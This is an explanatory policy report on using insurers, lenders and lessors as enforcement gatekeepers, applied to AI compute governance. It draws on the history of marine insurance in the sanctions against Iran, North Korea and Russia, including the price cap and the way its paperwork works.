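# Insurers, Lenders and Lessors as Enforcement Points for AI Compute Governance

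## Why governments enforce rules through private firms

Governments enforce many rules through private firms that the regulated party cannot easily do without. Airlines and banks check their customers' identities and turn some away. Insurers decline to cover tankers that carry sanctioned oil, and many ports refuse entry to uninsured tankers. Legal scholars call a private firm a gatekeeper if it can stop another party's wrongdoing by withholding a service that party needs.

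Enforcement through private firms became a practical matter for artificial intelligence in late 2026. On November 19 the United States issued a rule on remote access to AI chips, meaning the use of chips in another country over a network without importing them. Banks then delayed loans to data centers in Asia. Scholars developed the theory of gatekeeping mostly with accountants, lawyers and employers in mind, but their account of when it succeeds also applies to lenders, lessors and insurers.

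### When gatekeeping works

For example, a customer who drinks too much at a bar may drive and kill someone. The law punishes drunk drivers, but the threat of punishment works badly on people who are drunk. The bartender is sober, can see the customer's condition and controls the next drink, so many jurisdictions hold the bar liable if it keeps serving. Boatright (2007), in *Reluctant Guardians*, counts bartenders as gatekeepers alongside accountants, bankers, physicians and gun dealers.

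Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) gave this strategy its name and its standard analysis. It defines gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Such liability turns a wrongdoer's associates and market contacts into "de facto cops on the beat". Gatekeeper liability makes sense only if four conditions hold.

Governments have reason to enforce rules through private firms when ordinary penalties fail. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation explains why such penalties often fail, using the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which a rational offender weighs the gain from an offense against the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection. In that model, a state could save on policing by setting enormous fines, but many offenders cannot pay them, and a shell company that owns one old ship can shut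 down. The state then has to raise the probability of detection, which is expensive. Firms that already do business with the offender can often spot the offense earlier and at lower cost.

Private incentives must also be too weak to enforce the rules alone. An auditor who checks a company's accounts before it sells shares to the public has some reason to be strict even without a law, because investors who learn that the auditor missed a fraud will charge the auditor's later clients more for capital. But the company pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. According to Huang, the law professor John Coffee traced the gatekeepers' failure at Enron, the energy company whose fraud came to light in 2001, to this conflict. Boatright argues more generally that gatekeeping is largely a by-product of selling services for a fee.

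The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the conduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers offer. If one bar is strict about serving alcohol, its customers can go to a laxer one nearby, and even if every bar is strict, they can drink at home.

The last condition is that legal rules can make the gatekeeper detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. A bartender can usually tell when a customer is drunk, but a gun dealer often cannot tell what a buyer intends to do. Huang reports the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's warning that if gatekeepers who cannot tell good clients from bad face heavy liability, they charge everyone more and the good clients leave.

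Even where all of this holds, gatekeepers and the police can crowd each other out. In Huang's example, the police detect half of 100 wrongdoers and potential victims, working independently, also detect half, so together they find 75. If the police improve to 60, the victims' effort adds only 20 to the total instead of 25, so it is less worthwhile. Huang extends this reasoning to gatekeepers, who guard against penalties rather than crime. Heavier penalties on the wrongdoers make private effort more worthwhile, since each detection then counts for more.

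### What a gatekeeper can do

Refusing service is only one of the powers an intermediary may have. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that airlines must keep records on passengers and verify their identities, as well as deny boarding to some. Across industries, there are five such powers.

| Power | What the firm does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Declines the service at the outset | An airline denies boarding |
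| Attach conditions | Serves only on terms the customer must keep | A lender requires the borrower to keep the collateral in an agreed country |
| Watch | Checks identities, keeps records, monitors use | A bank logs who pays whom |
| Report | Tells the authorities what it suspects | A bank files a report on an odd transaction |
| Withdraw | Ends a service already under way | An insurer cancels a policy |

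A lender can ask for almost anything before it pays out the money, but for much less afterwards unless the contract lets it call the loan in. Lenders therefore rely heavily on loan conditions, which let them reconsider the loan throughout its term.

Reporting a client is less demanding for a firm than refusing to serve it. The legal scholars Gadinis and Mangels have proposed a general duty to report for lawyers, accountants and similar firms, modeled on the rules against money laundering. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a firm would satisfy the duty by passing on its suspicions and would not have to do anything more to disrupt the client's conduct. The weakness of reporting is that the conduct continues until an official acts on the report. Huang therefore recommends reporting where the state can deter wrongdoers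 by increasing the sanctions on them. Where the wrongdoer is in a country that will not cooperate, the state may be unable to use the information in a report, and refusal becomes much more important.

### How a state enlists them

The simplest method is for a state to forbid firms under its authority to insure, finance or maintain something. General Prohibition 10 in US export law, for example, forbids financing or servicing an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. Bans that depend on knowledge can discourage firms from investigating their clients. Boatright observes that a firm anxious to avoid complicity may gather a great deal of information about its clients or may "remain purposefully ignorant", which costs less. Regulators often respond by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

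A second method is for the state to require firms to make specified checks and to protect those that do so in good faith, even if the customer lied. Western governments used this method for their price cap on Russian oil. An insurer or bank could rely on an attestation, a signed statement from a trading party that the oil had sold at or below the capped price. This method gives firms certainty at low cost, but the state's records are only as reliable as the statements firms collect.

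Scholars disagree about whether such protection is wise. In Huang's summary, the law professor Frank Partnoy objects that gatekeepers overspend on meeting the requirements of a due-diligence defense. He argues that they would monitor clients more efficiently under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for a client's wrong however careful the firm was. Coffee also wants strict liability, with penalties tied to the gatekeeper's annual revenue so that no single client is worth the risk. The main argument against it is Hamdani's warning about good clients leaving. The right choice depends on how well a firm can tell its clients apart. Strict liability suits gatekeepers that can find the truth if they try, but it raises costs across the whole trade when they cannot.

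A state can threaten foreign firms with secondary sanctions when they are outside its authority and so not bound by its bans or duties to check. These sanctions are penalties for dealing with a sanctioned party, even outside the state's territory. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, many of the penalties it reimposed applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States (Farrell and Newman 2019). The threat had force because of the American position in the global financial network. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, protested that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", but European banks still had to choose between Iranian and American customers.

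### Watching a network and closing it

Farrell and Newman have a theory of why only some states can make such threats. International finance and communication networks tend to grow hubs because each new participant prefers to connect where most others already are. Once a hub exists, anyone who wants to replace it has to persuade a large group to move together. A state with authority over the hub can observe what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

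Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. It grew from roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when a bank without it had great difficulty moving money abroad. The United States and its European allies can both read SWIFT's traffic and cut banks off from it, so long as they agree with each other. American authorities can also oblige the companies at the internet's hubs to hand over information, but they lack the domestic institutions that would let them demand the exclusion of other states. Having a hub on its territory is therefore not enough for a state, which also needs laws that let it give the hub orders.

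Insurance was part of such a hub a century before SWIFT existed. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Harold James on Britain in the first era of globalization, when its central role in trade, finance and insurance let its military planners see where strategic goods were moving and how to interrupt them. They add that the theory does not extend to commodities that many suppliers sell and that need no shared infrastructure, because those trades have no hub to seize. A state that wants leverage over such a trade has to look for it in the services around the goods, such as payment or insurance.

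Excluding a firm can also make it harder to observe. A bank that loses access to SWIFT no longer sends messages there that others could read, and it has a strong incentive to find another route.

### Four questions to ask of any gatekeeper

Kraakman's conditions about penalties and private incentives settle whether a state has any reason to enlist a firm. Whether enlisting it will work depends on four further questions, which combine Kraakman's remaining conditions with Farrell and Newman's point about jurisdiction:

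1. How much of the market do the gatekeepers cover?
2. How good are the substitutes?
3. What can the gatekeepers see?
4. What do they lose by getting it wrong?

Coverage is the share of a service provided by firms that the enforcing states can command. Shipping looks promising because the insurers of most of the world's ocean-going tonnage belong to a single association. Even where coverage is high, however, a wrongdoer needs only one alternative, such as a weaker insurer, a more expensive lender, or going without the service. Enforcement therefore depends on how much worse the alternative is, and whether it stays worse once many customers need it.

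A gatekeeper's ordinary business determines what it can see. An insurer knows which ship it covers but may not know what the oil on board sold for. A lender to a data center sees the borrower's accounts and probably an inventory of the chips, but not normally what the borrower's tenants run on them.

A gatekeeper can err by serving a wrongdoer or by refusing an innocent customer, and the law usually penalizes only the first error. A firm has reason to ignore wrongdoing if the penalty is small relative to its fee, but a ruinous penalty leads it to turn away anyone doubtful, which is known as over-compliance. Competition can make over-compliance worse. Huang describes two gatekeepers who each raise their standards to push wrongdoers toward the other, until both are stricter than society would want. He cites banks that have left Caribbean countries altogether rather than stay for a larger share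 of the market, without bearing the harm to the customers they dropped.

How much each question matters depends on the state's goal. Excluding someone requires wide coverage and poor substitutes, while observing them can work with much less coverage, since one bank's records may be enough to expose a scheme. But harsh penalties for honest mistakes undermine observation, because they give firms a reason to drop the customers the state wants to watch.

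### Why computing power looks governable

Companies use computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard argument for regulating AI through compute. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset, algorithm or trained model can copy it again at almost no cost. Regulators can also count chips and measure their performance. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the making of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which are the hardest steps in chip production. This gives regulators an unusually strong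 starting position, because a few firms cover most of the supply and buyers have few substitutes.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to the argument. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and some dangerous specialized models, including military ones, need little compute. Controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle or to build their own supply chain. Monitoring at scale could threaten privacy and concentrate power, so the paper's recommendations include leaving small-scale computing alone.

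A more recent objection is that, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, the legal thresholds in force apply to training and have no equivalent for use. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can now get more out of a model after training, by letting it reason for longer or sample many answers. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only about 10²⁴ in a model that uses more computation when it runs. This weakens training thresholds more than it weakens control over chips, because running models that way for many users also takes a great many chips. The spread of capable models small enough for consumer hardware is a more serious problem for gatekeepers, because such models need no data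 center and so no lender, lessor or insurer.

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has required licenses to send the most capable AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China, with the stated purpose of slowing China's military modernization. BIS decides which chips need a license partly by total processing performance, its measure of a chip's computing power, and has changed the criteria more than once. The controls apply to hardware when it crosses a border or changes hands. A company in China that rents chips in Malaysia over a network imports nothing, which is why remote access became the subject of a separate rule.

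Several firms stand between a chip maker and an AI developer. Nvidia designs most AI chips, usually called GPUs, and contracts with a foundry, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into racks, which they sell directly or through distributors. The buyer may be a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google), a neocloud (a company that buys GPUs, often with borrowed money, and rents out their computing power), or a company that exists only to own the chips and lease them to someone else. Another firm may own the building that houses the chips. Because owning computing power takes so much money up front, the AI developer rents it and offers a model to its own customers.

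Some AI developers rely on fewer outside firms for compute. Heim and colleagues, who propose enlisting the firms that rent out compute as regulatory intermediaries, note that some AI companies run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with a hyperscaler. When the developer and the provider are the same company, there is no independent firm between the chips and their user.

A lender may hold AI chips as collateral, an insurer may cover them against fire, and a lessor owns them. All three have commercial reasons to know where the chips are, and export controls depend on that information. They have much less reason to know what anyone computes with the chips. Lenders have most influence over neoclouds and other owners that have to borrow, because a hyperscaler that buys its chips out of profits needs no bank's consent.

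## Ship liability insurance and the sanctions on Iran and North Korea

One association dominates the market for ship liability insurance and good substitutes are scarce, which makes the insurance seem an ideal point of enforcement. The European Union used it against Iranian oil in 2012, and the United Nations used it against North Korean shipping from 2016. But Iran's customers found other cover within months, and ships supplying North Korea often kept their Western cover by hiding what they were doing.

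### Why a tanker needs liability cover

Protection and indemnity (P&I) cover pays what a shipowner owes to others, such as the cost of cleaning up an oil spill. Treaties create much of the demand for it. The International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage requires any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of persistent oil in bulk to have a certificate confirming "insurance or other financial security". Another convention sets a similar requirement for the fuel that ships burn.

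*Oil Spill Insurance and the Shadow Fleet* (Hilgenstock, Kravtsev and Pavytska, 2025) describes how a ship gets its certificate. The insurer issues a document called a blue card. The flag state, the country where the owner has registered the ship, decides whether the cover is adequate and, if so, issues the certificate. Inspectors in the ports the ship visits can check its papers and detain it if they find something wrong. Companies that charter tankers usually demand the same cover in their contracts, so an uninsured owner loses customers as well as access to ports.

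The flag state is the weak point because shipowners can choose a lax one. Chatham House notes that maritime rules do not formally bar certificates from disreputable insurers, so a tanker can sail with a certificate that no solvent company backs. Port states can be stricter. India's shipping regulator, the Directorate General of Shipping, keeps a list of approved insurers from outside the main association. A government that denies a tanker good insurance therefore still depends on other governments to turn the ship away.

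### How the clubs share large claims

The main association is the International Group, made up of 12 not-for-profit mutual insurers known as P&I clubs. Together the clubs insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage (Schuler 2026, *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit*). Hilgenstock and colleagues found that the Group covered 84% of the tankers they could confirm had carried oil in 2024. Its share was 29% among tankers under 10,000 deadweight tons.

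No club could comfortably pay for a very large spill alone, so the clubs split big claims and buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) together. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) gives the current terms. A $1 billion claim would break down as follows:

| Part of the claim | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The ship's own club | $10 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through the pool | $90 million |
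| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Reinsurers, in three layers | $900 million |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Further cover bought by the Group | Nothing |

The Group also has its own reinsurance company in Bermuda, which bears up to about $104 million a year of the claims in the lowest reinsurance layer.

Pooling extends a government's ban well beyond the insurers it regulates. The EU's 2012 ban on insuring Iranian oil did not directly bind clubs outside the EU, but they followed it because the EU had authority over enough of the firms that shared the largest losses. West P&I's *Iran Sanctions* (2012), a notice from one of the clubs to its members, explains that EU clubs and EU reinsurers could no longer pay their shares of a claim involving Iranian oil. On today's figures, a non-EU club facing a $1 billion spill could have lost much of the $990 million it would normally recover from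 others. These clubs therefore changed their rules to exclude any voyage for which sanctions stopped the pool or the reinsurers from paying.

### The EU's 2012 ban

EU foreign ministers agreed on January 23, 2012 to ban the purchase and transport of Iranian oil. The regulation that followed in March also banned "insurance and re-insurance related to the import, purchase or transport" of Iranian crude and petroleum products (Article 11, reproduced in UK P&I Club's *EU Council Regulation 267 confirms sanctions on Iran oil transport*, 2012).

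The insurance ban reached further than the trade ban. An Indian or Japanese shipowner who took Iranian crude to Asia broke no EU law, but an EU insurer that covered the voyage did. The International Group objected that ships on lawful voyages would lose their cover, leaving the victims of a spill less protected. The clubs won only a delay, as Article 12 of the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) No 267/2012* (2012) allowed liability insurance for crude oil until July 1, 2012. In May, Britain sought more time, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Seeking Delay to EU's Iran Ship Insurance Ban* (2012). China, India, Japan and South Korea, Iran's four main customers, had not yet found a replacement for cover from London, but the EU kept to its date. West P&I advised members who could still lawfully carry Iranian oil to look for insurers or state guarantees not subject to the regulation.

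The regulation excused anyone who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it. But nobody had tested what evidence would satisfy that defense, and insurers read the ban broadly. In June, West P&I told shipowners not to load Iranian fuel even for their own engines. By August, British officials had said the ban did not apply to fuel for propulsion, although their view was not binding. European insurers also concluded that they could not cover any refinery that processed Iranian crude.

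### How Iran's customers replaced the cover

Japan's government took on the liability risk for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Private insurers there were offering only $8 million of cover, according to Insurance Journal (2012), while a very large tanker typically has $1 billion. On June 20, 2012, parliament passed a law guaranteeing up to $7.6 billion in liability per tanker. gCaptain's *Japan Dodges Embargo Loads Supertanker* reported that the first ship with the guarantee would load about 1.7 million barrels at Iran's Kharg Island around July 20. The liability convention accepts "other financial security" in place of insurance, so a government with good credit can provide the guarantee instead of an insurance club.

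India accepted weaker cover, with its insurers offering shipowners $50 million in cover, and India and China asked Iran's state tanker company to deliver the oil in its own ships (PortNews, 2012). By November, most ships in the trade were using Kish, a new Iranian insurer, according to Saul and Neligan (2012). The deputy chairman of the UK P&I Club warned that a spill off Singapore or Malaysia would be extremely expensive, and that coastal states would bear the risk of unreliable insurance.

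Indian officials shared the worry. They doubted the finances of Kish and a second Iranian insurer, Moallem, and wanted a government guarantee behind them. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that officials meanwhile approved the two insurers for three months at a time, and that when one approval lapsed on September 27, 2013, three oil cargoes had to wait at anchor outside Indian ports. By then the decision in India lay with its own shipping ministry, which could stop Iranian oil by withholding approval but wanted the oil.

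One Indian refiner, Mangalore Refinery, resumed buying Iranian crude in August 2013 on tankers that the two Iranian firms insured, and ran its 300,000-barrel-a-day plant with no insurance. Its managing director told Insurance Journal (2014) that this was a "calculated risk", since more than a quarter of its crude came from Iran.

These substitutes were good enough to keep oil moving but worse than the private insurance they replaced. When an interim nuclear deal suspended the EU's insurance ban in January 2014, Japanese buyers immediately prepared to return to private insurers, according to Reuters' *Japan oil buyers to move back to private insurance* (2014).

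### How much of the fall in exports was due to insurance

Iran's exports of crude and similar light oils fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012. The US Energy Information Administration's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013) calls the insurance measures "particularly effective". Huish, in an opinion piece supporting similar measures against Russia, wrote that they halted Iran's energy exports "within hours", but exports continued. Rhodium Group's *Iran Sanctions* (2013) puts them at 940,000 barrels a day in July 2012, the first month of the ban, and 1.46 million in December.

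The more difficult problem is that the insurance ban took effect within days of two other measures. The EU's embargo stopped its members from buying Iranian oil, and they had taken about a quarter of Iran's exports in 2011. Oil & Gas Journal's *Iran's oil exports* (2012) notes that they began cutting purchases well before July. From June 28 the United States also threatened financial sanctions against anyone who settled oil trades through Iran's central bank, with exceptions for countries that "significantly reduced" their purchases. Asian buyers thus had a reason to buy less even if they were fully insured.

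Japan offers the best evidence that the insurance ban reduced imports of Iranian oil independently of the banking sanctions. The United States had granted Japan an exception to the banking sanctions in March, so they do not easily explain why its imports fell to zero in July. Officials told gCaptain that refiners had planned their July cargoes without knowing whether the state guarantee would be ready. South Korean imports fell to zero in August. By the end of the year both countries had resumed imports, at just under 200,000 barrels a day each, although the EU ban was still in force. Earlier in 2012, Rhodium Group's *The Impact of Iran Sanctions Six Months In* had forecast that the insurance ban would end South Korean purchases altogether.

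Insurance therefore probably explains much of the sudden drop that summer and less of the lasting decline. Exports fell again, to an average of 1.1 million barrels a day in the first nine months of 2013, according to the EIA. By then buyers had found other cover for their ships, but they had to keep cutting purchases every six months to renew their exceptions from American sanctions. Insurance may still have played a part, because European insurers began dropping refineries that used Iranian crude when policies came up for renewal in April 2013. *Iranian Crude Exports Plummet Following Sanctions* (2015) reports that the fall between 2011 and 2014 was split about evenly between EU and Asian buyers. The embargo accounts for the European half, but nobody can confidently divide the Asian half between insurance and banking.

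### Insuring ships that trade with North Korea

Iran's oil was known to be Iranian, and the dispute was over who would insure it, whereas North Korea's shippers hid their ties to the country. The UN blacklisted the North Korean company Ocean Maritime Management in July 2014, but the company continued to use foreign-flagged ships, renamed ships and companies, and rented out crews. UN investigators found that these methods gave it access to foreign ports and insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *North Korean Shipping Company Evades UN Sanctions, Obtains Marine Insurance* (2016).

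The Security Council responded by widening the ban. *Resolution 2321 (2016)* told all states to stop their insurers and reinsurers from covering ships that North Korea owned, controlled or operated, "including through illicit means", unless a UN committee approved an exception. A year later, *Resolution 2397 (2017)* extended this to any ship that a state had reasonable grounds to believe had taken part in prohibited activities, so insurers now had to consider what a ship had done as well as who owned it.

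Insurers were badly placed to detect sanctions violations by the ships they covered. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019) describes a "massive increase" in illegal ship-to-ship transfers of petroleum and coal, and concludes that global insurers were unwittingly covering some of the vessels. It adds that insurers did not monitor their ships' tracking signals. In October 2018 the Yuk Tung, a tanker the UN had already barred from all ports, took part in a suspected illegal transfer with another ship, the Ocean Explorer. The Yuk Tung was broadcasting the identity number of a different vessel, which had reached a scrapyard in Bangladesh almost three weeks earlier. The panel traced a single illegal transfer of more than 57,000 barrels, worth $5.7 million, involving a vessel that a leading British insurer had covered.

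Watching the signals might not have been enough, since the false identity set off no alerts at flag states or commercial ship-tracking services. *Underwriting Proliferation*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, gives further reasons why insurers struggle. Brokers stand between insurers and their clients, so compliance staff depend on second-hand information. Governments had also given insurers little guidance. Much of what insurers did was to check names against sanctions lists or void contracts afterwards.

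Authorities have since put growing pressure on insurers to make more extensive checks, according to *Sanctions* (2026) by IUMI, the marine insurers' international association. IUMI cites US guidance from May 2020 that covered manipulated tracking signals, customer checks and the use of insurance policy provisions.

### Penalties and sanctions clauses

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces American sanctions, has published settlements with several marine insurers, and the fines have been small. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for August 6, 2015* (2015) reports that Navigators, a New York insurer, agreed to pay $271,815 for 48 apparent violations. The United States had forbidden insuring North Korean-flagged ships since 2006, but between 2008 and 2011 Navigators issued 24 P&I policies on them and collected $1.14 million in premiums. It had no formal sanctions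 compliance program, and staff at its London branch had misread the rules. The settlement also covered claims involving Iran, Sudan and Cuba, yet it was less than a quarter of the premiums on the North Korean ships alone.

The American Club, the International Group's New York member, paid $348,000 for 55 apparent violations, mainly claims and guarantees involving Cuba, Sudan and Iran, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for May 9, 2013* (2013). OFAC reduced the penalty from a base of $1.73 million, partly because the club's conduct did not appear willful or reckless. The insurer AIG paid $148,698 for 555 apparent violations involving about $397,000 in premiums and claims, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for June 26, 2017* (2017). Including Navigators, the three firms paid about $770,000 for 658 apparent violations. Penalties of this size are unlikely to deter a large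 insurer, although an investigation also costs money, and Navigators and AIG both reported themselves.

Britain has since imposed a heavier penalty, sanctioning the insurer Maritime Mutual over alleged support for Russia's energy sector. The company denied the allegation to Life Insurance International, saying it insured neither shadow-fleet tankers nor ships carrying Russian oil.

AIG's case centred on sanctions clauses, the industry's main tool for compliance. Every club in the International Group has rules that withdraw or exclude cover while a ship is on a voyage that breaches sanctions, whether or not the club detects the breach. If an owner loads a forbidden cargo and the ship spills oil on that voyage, the club will not pay. Most of AIG's policies had sanctions clauses, but they were too narrow, and some customers who knew about them bought separate policies for single shipments that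 had no such clause. OFAC advises insurers of global risks to write an explicit exclusion for anything that would violate US sanctions.

A sanctions clause takes the insurer little work because it leaves the checking to the shipowner, who is much better placed to know what is on board. UK P&I Club's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea* records a January 2019 warning from all the clubs that members who breached the North Korea sanctions would lose their cover. That is a serious threat to an owner with a fleet and a reputation, but much less of one to a shell company with one old tanker, which could not pay for a large spill anyway. The clause also protects the insurer more reliably than it stops the ship, because a ship that has lost its cover can still show its certificate in port until someone discovers the breach.

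### War-risk cover in the Gulf in 2026

Insurers withdrew some war-risk cover from the Persian Gulf in March 2026 for commercial reasons, without any government telling them to. The episode helps show how much insurance can do by itself. As fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran escalated, reinsurers pulled out of war risks in the region. On March 1 several clubs gave 72 hours' notice that they would cancel certain war-risk policies, effective March 5, because without reinsurance they would have carried the whole risk themselves. The clubs' ordinary mutual P&I cover continued.

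Schuler reported on March 2 that traffic through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen from about 138 ships a day to as few as 28. A multinational naval information center suggested that the availability of insurance might now be the main factor deciding whether ships sailed. But traffic collapsed before the cancellations took effect, while missiles and drones were hitting merchant ships. Some owners may have stayed away because a ship that entered the Gulf on March 2 might still have been there when its cover ended. Bloomberg's *Insurance Clubs to Halt Ship War-Risk Cover in Persian Gulf* (2026) reported that other insurers still offered cover, and gCaptain found that owners could buy it for single voyages. West P&I's *The Straits of Hormuz Guidance to Members* (2026) told some members that they could buy back the lost cover. Replacement cover could also be withdrawn quickly. On March 12, the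 UK P&I Club's reinsurers cancelled cover for transits of the strait at 24 hours' notice, according to Beveridge's *Extension of Cover for War Liabilities in the Persian/Arabian Gulf* (2026).

The US government then acted as an insurer, as Japan had in 2012. By spring it had doubled its backstop for maritime insurance to $40 billion, but gCaptain reported that shipowners were still largely staying away. Japan's much smaller guarantee had brought its tankers back to Kharg Island within weeks, because the voyage was safe and the lack of insurance was the main obstacle. In the Gulf in 2026, owners also feared for their ships and crews, and more insurance could not make the voyage safer.

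## The price cap on Russian oil

The EU's 2012 ban on insuring Iranian oil applied regardless of the oil's price. In 2022 Western governments tried a conditional rule against Russia, a much larger exporter. Their shipowners, insurers and banks may handle Russian oil bound for other countries, but only if it sells at or below a set price. To comply, an insurer needs to know a cargo's sale price, which insurers ordinarily don't know.

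### Why governments chose a cap over a ban

The EU's sixth sanctions package, from June 2022, would have banned European firms from insuring or financing shipments of Russian oil to any country. *Sanction in limbo* (Liboreiro, 2026) reports that the Biden administration feared another jump in energy prices and persuaded the Europeans to accept a price cap instead. The G7, the EU and Australia introduced the cap on December 5, 2022, at $60 a barrel for crude. The EU's embargo on seaborne Russian crude took effect the same day, so the cap's effect has been hard to measure.

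The cap was meant to reduce Russia's oil revenue while keeping its oil on the market. According to a policy brief from the Harvard Kennedy School, it limits what a single supplier receives, and only when the sale uses particular services, whereas an ordinary price control applies to everyone who trades a good. The idea was that Russia would rather sell at $60 a barrel than not sell at all, and that buyers such as India could get the discount without joining the sanctions. The designers worried most that Russia would stop exporting out of spite. Ben Harris, who worked on the cap at the US Treasury, told The Bell that they eventually judged Russia too dependent on energy exports to do so.

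For the price cap to work, Russia had to need Western services. In October 2022, two months before the cap began, those services handled 83% of Russian crude exports, according to *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. By December 2023 the share was about 30%, because Russia had moved much of its oil to a shadow fleet of tankers with obscure owners and no mainstream Western insurance.

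### How the level has changed

The coalition meant to adjust the cap periodically but left it at $60 for almost three years. Britain and the EU then lowered it without the United States.

| Date | Level for crude | Who |
|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2022 | $60 | G7, EU and Australia |
| September 2, 2025 | $47.60 | UK |
| September 3, 2025 | $47.60 | EU |
| Early 2026 | $44.10 | EU and UK |
| March to June 2026 | Cap suspended for oil already loaded on ships | United States |
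| July 2026 | $44.10, fixed until July 15, 2027 | EU |

Refined products have had separate caps since February 2023, of $100 for premium products such as diesel and $45 for cheaper ones.

The EU's 2025 decision also introduced a formula that would set the cap 15% below the market price, as Telegraph.ng reported in *EU approves 18th sanctions package on Russia over Ukraine war*. The EU would recalculate the cap every six months, according to Verhelst (2026), in *EU pushes to extend price cap on Russian oil by 6 months*. A cap of $47.60 thus corresponds to a market price of $56, and a cap of $44.10 to about $52. The war with Iran then drove prices up. RUSI's *The Future of Russian Sanctions After the Hormuz Crisis* puts Urals, Russia's main export grade, close to $70. At that price, the formula would have given a cap of nearly $60.

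EU governments instead suspended the formula for a year, with an interim review, according to Steptoe's *EU Council Adopts 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia*. Unnamed EU officials estimated that Russia would otherwise have earned another €3.5 billion over 12 months (Primorske novice's *Ocene EU* (2026)). That figure depends on whether cargoes that use European services sell at the cap, and the evidence below suggests that many do not.

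The United States instead loosened its restrictions. It had kept its cap at $60, and in March 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz closed, it licensed firms to handle Russian oil already on the water. Reed Smith's *Temporary US sanctions relief for Russian seaborne oil products* notes that the license paused the US cap and permitted dealings with tankers under US sanctions. The license expired on June 17 (S&P Global's *US lets Russian oil sanctions waiver expire amid Iran deal* (2026)).

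As a result, a cargo at $55 a barrel can be lawful for an American insurer and unlawful for a British one. In practice the lower cap probably binds all the clubs in the International Group, as the EU's Iran ban did, because the clubs share large claims.

### One cargo through the paperwork

Suppose in the summer of 2024 a trader buys 700,000 barrels of Urals crude at a Russian port on the Baltic and sells them to a refinery in India. A bank finances the purchase, a Greek company provides the tanker, and a P&I club insures the tanker. US guidance sorts these firms into three tiers by how easily they can find out the price.

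| Firm | What it knows about the price | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Trader (tier 1) | Negotiated it | Invoices, contracts or similar proof |
| Bank financing the trade (tier 2) | Can sometimes ask for it | The same proof, or a signed statement from its customer if proof is impracticable |
| Shipowner and P&I club (tier 3) | Does not normally see it | A signed statement from its customer |

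The trader gives the shipowner a signed statement, called an attestation, and the shipowner gives one to its insurance club without having seen the sales contract. The club therefore relies on the shipowner, who relies on the trader. Mondaq's *OFAC Releases Price Cap Determination and Guidance* adds that firms in the same tier as shipowners and insurers could also meet the requirement through a sanctions exclusion clause in their contracts, which marine insurers already used.

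Every firm in the chain has to keep its records for five years, according to Steptoe's *OFAC Publishes Determination and Guidance on Implementing the Price Cap Policy*. In return, a firm that collected the required documents in good faith gets a safe harbor from strict liability, but a trader who lied does not. OFAC says that a customer's refusal to supply the documents may indicate that the customer paid more than the cap, so an insurer that covered the voyage despite a refusal would struggle to show good faith.

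OFAC tightened these terms in December 2023. Thompson Hine's *OFAC Updates Its Guidance on the Price Caps on Russian Oil* (2024) describes two new expectations. Firms now need an attestation for each loading, within a fixed time, and must keep, provide or obtain an itemized list of other costs, such as freight. US firms had until February 19, 2024 to comply.

The cap stops applying once the cargo clears customs in India. If a refinery there turns the crude into diesel and exports it, the cap doesn't cover the diesel, but if someone ships the crude onward without substantially transforming it, the cap applies again (Lewis Brisbois' *Crude D'Etat*).

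### Hiding the price in the freight

The itemized list addresses a weakness in the cap, which limits the price of the oil at the port of loading (the "free on board" price) and excludes shipping and insurance. A seller with a stake in the company that arranges the shipping can therefore move part of the oil price onto the freight bill.

Suppose that the Indian refinery is willing to pay $78 a barrel on delivery, and that shipping and insurance really cost $8. The oil is then worth $70 at the Russian port, $10 above the cap that applied in 2024. The seller writes the invoices like this:

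| Per barrel | Real value | On the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Oil at the Russian port | $70 | $59 |
| Freight, insurance and other costs | $8 | $19 |
| Total the refinery pays | $78 | $78 |

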